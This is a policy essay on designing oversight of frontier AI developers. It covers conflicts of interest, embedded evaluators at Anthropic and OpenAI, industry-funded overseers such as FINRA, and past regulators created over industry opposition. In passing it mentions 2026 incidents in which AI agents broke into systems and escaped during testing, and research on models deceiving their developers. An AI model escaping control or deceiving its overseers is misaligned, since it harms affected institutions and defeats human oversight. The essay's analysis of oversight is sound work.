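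Two appointments show a stricter and a looser approach to conflicts of interest. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on. David Sacks sold some investments before advising the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, and received waivers for others. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he or his firm had kept 449 investments linked to AI. Sacks denied using the post to enrich himself. A commissioner with that portfolio would have to withdraw from many decisions or rely on waivers, though his supporters could reasonably say that an adviser needs experience of the industry.

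Disclosure helps outsiders judge such cases. Commissioners confirmed by the Senate must publish their financial interests. Temporary advisers like Sacks often report theirs confidentially, so the public may see a waiver without seeing everything it covers. A law on frontier AI could require full disclosure from anyone who advises on a particular model, whatever their job title.

Cooling-off periods limit what officials may do for a company after they leave office. American law bars many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, and some very senior ones for two. They may usually join a regulated company at once and advise it behind the scenes. Members of the European Commission face limits on lobbying it for two years, and its president for three. The European rules give officials less reason to please a future employer, but neither system removes that temptation.

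A ban on working for any frontier developer would be stronger, but it would put off many candidates. The regulator could pay former staff while the ban lasted. If ten specialists left each year and each received $500,000 a year for two years, the cost would settle at $10 million a year, or 5% of the $200 million budget in the earlier example. These payments would look generous beside ordinary government salaries, but they might be worth paying to keep the people who test the models independent.

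Paying commissioners more while they serve would help with recruitment. Wilf-Townsend notes that government pay scales make it hard to hire scarce technical experts. The accounting regulator's fee allows it to pay market wages, according to the Bloomberg Tax opinion article *PCAOB's Leadership Changes Reflect Politics Overtaking Mission*. But no public body could match the highest offers from AI companies, and high pay does little to reduce conflicts of interest from a commissioner's shares or friendships. Politicians can also use pay to put pressure on commissioners, as the SEC's cuts to salaries at the accounting regulator showed.

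### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the defence secretary shows what an official who answers to the president can do to an AI company. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept restrictions. In late February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally apply to foreign suppliers. Wilf-Townsend reports that Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

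The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

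Whichever court was right, a dispute over one contract threatened Anthropic's business with customers who had no part in it. If the president also controlled a regulator that could block models, a company might have to give way on an unrelated matter to get a product approved. Gorsuch raised a similar concern about presidential control of many agencies at once, asking whether a business "out of favor" that survived one agency's investigation could survive action by the next. Wilf-Townsend adds that a president could use a regulator to favour a national champion, which would harm its competitors and the public.

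This fear also gives the companies a respectable reason to prefer private auditors, whom they may be able to choose, to public officials. Industry leaders repeatedly endorsed an independent oversight body before Congress in 2023, when the law still allowed one. Now that the Court has ruled out most such bodies, a company can endorse an independent regulator with little risk of getting one, and oppose any other kind as too political.

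A company's other positions help show whether the fear is sincere. Anthropic suffered most from presidential discretion, yet it modelled its June plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, whose head the president can dismiss. The plan's limits on blocking a model and its protections against favouritism both remain possible after *Slaughter*. A company that rejected those safeguards as well would look more interested in avoiding a regulator than in making one fair.

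The lack of a regulator did not protect Anthropic from the president's officials either, as the designation and the June export controls showed. A new regulator could give the president another way to pressure firms, but the law creating it could also require it to publish its reasons and meet deadlines, and let firms appeal quickly to a court.

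## Can an overseer that the industry pays for and helps to run be trusted?

Now that presidents can dismiss the leaders of most federal regulators, a private overseer may look like the safer choice. Several plans from 2026 rely on one, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit outside evaluators. But an overseer may go easy on the companies that pay it. Versions of this arrangement have had very different results in stockbroking, pollution control, bond ratings and aircraft certification.

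### How FINRA works

American stockbrokers have had a private overseer since 1939. The Maloney Act of 1938 lets an association of brokers register with the SEC, the securities regulator, and then make and enforce rules for its members. FINRA took over this role in 2007. It is a non-profit corporation, but almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, so expulsion effectively puts a firm out of business.

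The SEC can overrule FINRA at almost every stage. It approves most new rules and can rewrite existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove directors who abuse their authority.

FINRA raises more than $1 billion a year, mostly from fees based on a firm's revenue, its trading and the number of brokers it employs. The industry holds ten seats on the board, and member firms elect seven of them: three for small firms, one for medium-sized firms and three for large ones. Public members must outnumber industry members and may not have significant business ties to brokers.

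Critics say FINRA is too gentle with large firms. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG, a consulting firm, thought at least 13 qualified, though it advises lawyers who work on securities cases and so has some interest in finding bad brokers. But FINRA's fines are not always trivial. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, roughly 4% of the company's revenue that year.

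*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Many of those who lost their jobs for misconduct found new ones in the industry within a year. The data came from FINRA's public register, so FINRA had exposed these advisers without removing them from the industry.

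Industry money pays for many inspections. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8% of the investment advisers it supervises alone, while it and FINRA, which the industry funds, together examined more than half of the brokers.

A frontier AI regulator modeled on FINRA would have far fewer members. More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA, whereas in the earlier example of five developers, the largest would pay 35% of a revenue-based levy. The regulator's work would also be harder, because FINRA mostly punishes misconduct after it happens and rarely has to predict whether a new product could cause a disaster.

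### The plans for AI

In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would use test scores to decide which models count as frontier, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies could not train models to pass them. The rules would apply only to frontier models, whether open or closed, from any country. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

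The voluntary review, up to 30 days before release, would become compulsory once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, so developers with influence over the body could keep postponing compulsory review. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory review.

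An independent board would reduce that danger. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said that most of the board's members should be independent, and that these should include winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026, but by early December nobody had created it.

The Treasury plan appeared in the press the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a proposal for an independent agency that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal. AI companies and Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks, would set safety standards together. Claims Journal's report did not specify which tests the agency would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. David Sacks said in July that a self-regulatory body had merit, though he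 has also called a FINRA for AI a Trojan horse.

The SEC has experience supervising a private regulator but no experience testing AI models. Congress has given other agencies similar supervisory roles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, supervises a private corporation that writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid. This arrangement may be a better model for AI because the corporation's main job is to prevent rare, severe failures.

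On 29 September, the administration adopted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of control in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

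The six signatories set a deadline of 31 December, by which each should have an internal team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls, according to Stan. Each should also have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The target for board committees is softer, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by that January date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These commitments do not require a company to delay a model if its auditor finds a fault.

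Dario Amodei has suggested another arrangement, in which private evaluators licensed by the government would test models. The government would still decide whether to block a release, as in his June plan. Officials would have some control over evaluators, because they could revoke the licence of one that overlooks faults. But if developers may choose among licensed evaluators, they could still look for a lenient one. They could do the same under California's new register of AI auditors.

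| Arrangement | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, at first | The body, if the developer submits the model | Only the developer |
| Hassabis's body, later | The body | The body, by failing the model |
| Treasury plan | An agency reporting to the SEC | Not settled |
| White House accord | The developer, then an auditor it hires | Only the developer |
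| Amodei's licensed evaluators | Private evaluators | The government |

The Commerce Department could still use export controls under any of these arrangements, as it did in June.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In his September pledge, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to leave out some sensitive information.

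The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can redact. METR spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, but outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

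The redactions did not hide the conclusion, which led some people in the field to call for new rules. METR could also say what kinds of evidence were missing. A company that wanted only favourable publicity would probably not have agreed to those terms.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work but received free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to refuse payment.

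However, an overseer can depend on a company for more than money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR cannot do this work without access that Anthropic may withdraw. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that a financial auditor with such ties might have to step aside. The comparison with banks also fails because METR lacks the authority of government supervisors, whom a bank cannot send away.

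OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors and named them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December without payment, though OpenAI will cover the cost of computing power. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

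Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes more of the agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

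Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight.

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), objecting that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Since nobody forced the company to admit anyone, the programme is still an improvement on testing from outside.

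Embedded evaluators can also see things that a review before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Hassabis's 30-day review would have come too late for the same reason. OpenAI's rule about internal models is therefore a serious limit, because it bars Transluce from telling the public about the models most likely to cause such an incident.

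### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required many factories to choose and pay an auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

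About half of the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles such as soot and dust. Engineers sent by the researchers to measure the same factories found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much pollution varies between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

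A calculation shows why auditors might behave this way. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If the developer would replace an auditor that reported a serious fault, reporting one would cost the auditor $10 million. If an agency assigned auditors, reporting the fault would cost nothing. Suppose the agency also repeated one audit in five and barred any auditor that had hidden a fault. Being barred would cost the auditor the same $10 million, so hiding a fault would have an expected cost of $2 million.

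The experiment changed how auditors were paid, assigned and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Soot tests are also easier to repeat than AI tests, because two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings, while two evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. And Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that broke the limits, so an honest report had consequences. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor and no regulator acts on the report, which makes the accord weaker than the system that failed in Gujarat.

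### Credit ratings before 2008

Bond ratings provide a way to test the effect of changing only who pays. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They originally charged investors, who wanted accurate ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974.

Three accounting researchers, Xuefeng Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, used the four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the agency had more to gain, such as those likely to bring higher fees.

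The consequences became much worse when banks began selling complex securities made from home loans. A few banks brought the agencies a great deal of business and could take a deal elsewhere if they disliked the rating. In 2011, the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis reported that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating, triple-A, in 2006.

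Payment was not the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, as did many investors and officials. Ratings of ordinary company bonds, which borrowers also paid for, held up much better. Conflicts of interest seem to do most damage when, as with frontier AI, the product is new, a few customers provide much of the income, and nobody can check the judgment for years.

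After the crisis, the US Senate voted for a remedy much like Gujarat's, in which a board would assign agencies to rate these securities. The final law, passed in 2010, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system, so borrowers still choose and pay their raters.

### Boeing and the 737 Max

The Federal Aviation Administration authorised Boeing employees to certify much of the 737 Max, while Boeing paid and managed them. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the two 737 Max crashes published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

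More independent examiners might not have prevented the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both. The officials they misled worked for the government, but their independence did not help because Boeing controlled the information. This supports giving AI evaluators deep access, whoever employs them.

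The FAA had also delegated work to company engineers for decades before the 737 Max, and in that time flying on American airlines became extremely safe. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

### Expertise, speed and the critics

Supporters of an industry-funded body argue that it could hire people whom a government cannot afford and change its tests faster than a legislature can change a law. The FAA and FINRA give some support to the point about expertise, but the evidence on speed is less clear. The European Union took more than five years to go from its first draft of the AI Act to enforcement against frontier developers. METR began work at Anthropic in August and published its assessment 12 weeks later, but under a private agreement and without any new institution.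 Hassabis's proposed body would need months of negotiation over money, membership and tests. It would also need a law to make its decisions binding.

Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, criticised the self-regulatory model in a September 2026 piece for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, quoted by Kahn, called self-regulation "not viable" because it would inevitably create conflicts of interest. The ratings agencies and Gujarat's auditors are stronger evidence for that view than FINRA is, because FINRA's members cannot choose another overseer.

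A weak private body may also make a stronger public one less likely. Basu reported that after the White House ceremony, Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". If legislators accept Sacks's view, the accord could delay a law. But under the present administration, the realistic alternative may be no oversight body. If so, even voluntary evaluators are worth having, as long as nobody mistakes them for a regulator.

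### What would make such a body credible

An overseer can be honest even if the industry pays for it, because the source of the money matters less than who has the power to choose, dismiss or ignore the overseer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when factories could no longer choose them or withhold their fees. AI developers could similarly pay for oversight through a common fund, as taxpayers could.

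| Condition | FINRA | Hassabis's body | White House accord | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cannot leave | Yes | Only once review is compulsory | No | No |
| Somebody else chooses the examiner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A public agency can overrule the examiner | Yes, the SEC | Yes, in outline | No | No |
| A bad finding can stop the company | Yes | Only once review is compulsory | No | No |

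FINRA meets all four conditions and still attracts complaints about leniency, so the conditions are a minimum. A body for AI would also need random checks on its examiners' work, because few outsiders could tell a careful assessment from a careless one, and a way to handle confidential evidence. Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public and from rivals, but not from a public agency that can protect it. Evaluators could send the agency their full reports and publish shorter ones. OpenAI's full Transluce report is currently set to go to a committee of the foundation that oversees the company.

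Hassabis's plan could meet the conditions if a law set a date for compulsory review, or let the supervising agency choose one, instead of leaving the timing to the body itself. The accord's signatories, who have to hire auditors by 31 December, could improve their own arrangement sooner by putting the fees into a common fund and letting an outsider assign the auditors. A voluntary arrangement cannot create the power to stop a release, because a company that grants this power can take it back when an evaluator first tries to use it.

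## When has a regulator been created over an industry's opposition?

Congress has several times created or strengthened a regulator despite strong industry opposition. It set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934, gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over new medicines in 1938, strengthened that control in 1962, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. Each time, the industry lost the final vote but won concessions on the details.

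### Wall Street and the SEC

Share prices collapsed in October 1929. In Senate hearings a few years later, the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora exposed how Wall Street insiders had profited at the expense of other investors. In February 1934, supporters of President Franklin Roosevelt introduced a bill to put stock exchanges under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Richard Whitney, the president of the New York Stock Exchange, led the opposition. Whitney (1934) told Congress that the bill would give the government many functions of company management and could destroy the market investors relied on to turn shares into cash. A manufacturers' leader said it would interfere with "the essential supply of capital to business", according to Cry Wolf Project's *Security Exchange Act of 1934*. Time's *Read the Bill!* reported that brokerage firms wired warnings about the bill to managers in 1,200 branch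 offices.

But the industry was divided. Traflet's *Lessons in Crisis Mismanagement from the 1929 Crash* contrasts Whitney's "Old Guard" with the brokers who earned commissions from ordinary investors. These brokers wanted more say in running the exchange and would accept a modified bill. Whitney also hurt his side by refusing to give Pecora information and calling the exchange "a perfect institution".

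The law passed in June 1934 with two large concessions. The exchange could go on policing its own members, although the SEC could change its rules. Senator Carter Glass, who thought the FTC too harsh, persuaded Congress to give the work to a new agency, the SEC. Business interests supported Glass because they hoped for more influence over the new agency, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. James Landis, an FTC commissioner who had worked on the bill, resisted the change because he feared that business would gain that influence.

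Business gained less from the new agency than it had hoped. The SEC's first chairman, Joseph Kennedy, had been a speculator but proposed serious reforms. In 1937 a later chairman, William O. Douglas, threatened to nationalise the exchange unless it cooperated. The exchange's board then approved a reorganisation, but carried it out only after a clerk discovered in 1938 that Whitney had been stealing from a fund for employees.

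Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, cites the 1934 law in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* as a reason to let the AI industry police itself under light supervision. Gruver does not mention how much pressure it took to make the exchange reform. According to the SEC Historical Society, the SEC usually let exchanges take the lead for almost four decades, but after several crises it asked Congress for stronger powers over them.

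### Medicines in 1938 and 1962

A bill to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906 reached Congress in June 1933. Drug companies said the bill would take away Americans' right to treat themselves and make the agriculture secretary a "Czar" over their industry. Publishers feared losing advertising. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that its opponents expected some law to pass, so they tried to make it too narrow to disrupt their business but respectable enough to satisfy the public.

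The drafters did not try to require licenses for products before sale. Cavers thought licensing would protect consumers much better if it could be made to work, but he also thought Congress would never have accepted it.

In autumn 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous chemical. Its staff had checked only the mixture's appearance, flavour and fragrance. The medicine killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). The FDA recovered almost all the unused stock, but it could legally do so only because the company had called the product an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions containing alcohol.

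*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts how the deaths revived a stalled bill and led Congress to add a power missing from the original draft. From 1938 a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Opponents kept fighting other parts of the bill until the last weeks, and the final law left the industry several advantages. The FTC, which had lobbied hard to keep control of advertising, did so, with weaker penalties than the FDA's supporters wanted. Apple growers, who feared limits on insecticide residues, won an extra way to challenge rules in court. And a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

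Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug companies' prices in 1959 and later proposed a law to lower them. The companies warned doctors that more government control would threaten their independence, and the American Medical Association joined the opposition. Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* describes the bill as "all but dead" until the summer of 1962. Americans then learned that thalidomide, which pregnant women had taken, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in Europe.

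An FDA reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market, so the existing law had largely worked. The disaster still led Congress to strengthen it by passing the parts of Kefauver's bill that dealt with testing. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and could not sell it until the FDA had approved it. But the industry defeated the parts of the bill that threatened its profits. *Orphans in the Market* notes that Congress removed most of the measures intended to increase price competition.

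### The consumer bureau

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed an agency for consumer loans in 2007, before the financial crisis. By 2009 millions of Americans had lost their homes or were behind on their mortgages, and President Barack Obama asked Congress to create one. Banks and the US Chamber of Commerce objected that the agency would duplicate existing regulators and make credit scarcer. The Chamber ran advertisements suggesting the agency might regulate a local butcher who let customers pay later.

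The Senate passed the final law in July 2010 by 60 votes to 39, with three Republicans in favour. Opponents had won several exemptions and checks. The bureau has no authority over most car dealers, and banks with assets of $10 billion or less kept their existing examiners. A council of financial regulators can cancel one of the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote if the rule threatens the financial system.

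The bureau's supporters won it protection from future politicians. A single director would serve a five-year term, and the president could dismiss them only for cause. The bureau would get its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, instead of asking Congress for it every year.

### Bargaining for a weak agency

The political scientist Terry Moe explained this kind of bargain in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Opponents who can't prevent an agency from being created still have votes that its supporters need, so they can demand changes to its structure. They ask for procedures that let them appeal and delay decisions, and for ways for friendly politicians to intervene. Adam R Brown's *Moe*, an archive of student notes on the chapter, quotes Moe's statement that opponents "want structures that work against effective performance".

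Moe argues that supporters also make an agency less effective. They know that their opponents may win a later election, so they protect the agency with rigid rules and limits on political control. Presidents then add their own arrangements. One of Moe's examples is the American workplace safety agency. Unions imposed strict duties on it, while business obtained a fragmented structure.

The apple growers' court challenges and the council's veto over the consumer bureau fit Moe's argument well. The SEC fits less well, because business helped choose its structure but still faced a strong regulator. In 1962 the drug companies did better by limiting what the FDA could regulate. An AI industry that used the same approach might accept a powerful regulator but keep it from regulating models that companies use only internally.

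Moe's argument also helps explain why deadlines matter in proposals for AI. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, as under the 1938 drug law, a company could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so opponents could weaken the review by keeping the testers short of staff. Opponents also no longer need to bargain for presidential control of most regulators, because the Supreme Court granted it in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

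### The fight after 2010

In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm anyone as director of the consumer bureau unless Congress weakened it. They wanted a commission to replace the single director, Congress to set the bureau's budget each year, and other regulators to be able to veto its rules more easily. Without a director, the bureau could not fully supervise payday lenders and other companies that were not banks.

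Obama passed over Warren and nominated Richard Cordray, whom Republicans blocked in December 2011. The next month, Obama appointed him without a Senate vote while the Senate was holding only brief sessions. The Supreme Court later ruled that other appointments made in the same way were unlawful, but by then the Senate had confirmed Cordray. The bureau had waited about 18 months for its first director, and his appointment was not legally secure for another 18 months.

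Companies also challenged the bureau in court. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. An association of payday lenders argued that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional because Congress did not approve it each year. The Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). It held that Congress need only pass a law that identifies the money's source and purpose.

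The funding was lawful, but the bureau received it only if its director asked for it. In February 2025 President Trump's acting director, Russell Vought, ordered staff to stop most of their work and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a long court fight. In July Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half, from about $823 million a year to $446 million.

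Later that year the administration argued that the Federal Reserve had no profits from which it could lawfully pay the bureau. A federal judge disagreed in December, and Vought asked for more money in January 2026. These events show that a president can disable a regulator without repealing the law that created it. They don't prove that banks ordered the cuts, because the administration was shrinking many agencies. Creating the bureau still helped consumers, for whom it had obtained about $20 billion in relief by its own count.

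### How late 2026 compares

The four laws had several conditions in common, but the present situation matches only some of them.

| Condition | Earlier cases | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Lost savings, deaths, birth defects and lost homes | Break-ins by AI agents, but no mass deaths |
| A bill already under discussion | Yes | Yes, though bills from this Congress lapse on 3 January |
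| A divided industry | Clearly in 1934, less so later | Yes |
| A president willing to sign | Yes | Doubtful |
| The president's party controls Congress | Yes | Not from January |

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 76% of Americans, including 68% of Republicans, said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among people who use AI every day, 73% said so. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 24% had at least some trust in the companies' leaders.

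Support for a new agency depends more on how the question is asked. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 33% of respondents picked a new federal agency as one of the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48%. The two results are compatible, since someone can approve of an agency without ranking it highly, but they leave room for companies to campaign for a private overseer instead.

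Politicians also need to know how much voters care about AI. Navigator Research found that 21% put it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025, compared with 61% for the cost of living. Neither party has an obvious advantage on AI, since 39% of adults trust neither to handle it well (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

A bill that an industry opposes may not need wide public attention to pass. Cavers found that the New York Times had apparently put the 1933–38 drug bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. National women's organisations kept pressing Congress while most people knew nothing about the bill. AI safety groups and company employees might do the same now, though they face an industry with far more money.

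The AI incidents of 2026 are less useful to a campaign for a regulator than the earlier disasters were. They showed that safeguards had failed, but the main victims were companies and institutions, and few voters could name anyone who was hurt. The elixir deaths also showed which legal power was missing, whereas a review before release would have come too late to stop the AI agents that escaped during testing.

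Frontier developers are more openly divided than the drug companies were. Baird argues that when an industry warns of catastrophe, the debate over whether government should act ought to be over. Industries have accepted regulation in principle before and still fought over its content. In 1933, many witnesses who attacked the drug bill began by admitting that the old law needed changes. Baird also wants Congress to set up a commission that would report within six months. The commission could help the new Congress start with a better-prepared bill, but it might also give opponents a reason to wait.

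The largest difference between those cases and today is the president. Roosevelt, Kennedy and Obama all signed the laws, and their parties controlled Congress. Trump has shown little interest in a binding regulator and could veto a bill from the new Democratic Congress. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so a law before 2029 would probably need Republican support. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has proposed an office with blocking power, which makes that support more plausible.

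### Disasters that produced no regulator

Studying only cases in which a regulator was created makes disasters look more influential than they are. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars commonly trace new regulation to a crisis or tragedy, but this is little evidence of how often a tragedy changes the law. If 40 scandals led to four new regulators, every new regulator would have followed a scandal, even though only one scandal in ten produced one.

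Many scandals have not led to a new regulator. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Congress then made credit freezes free but did not create a data protection agency. The Equifax breach may be a closer precedent for the AI break-ins than thalidomide is, because the harm was spread thinly across many people and was hard to see.
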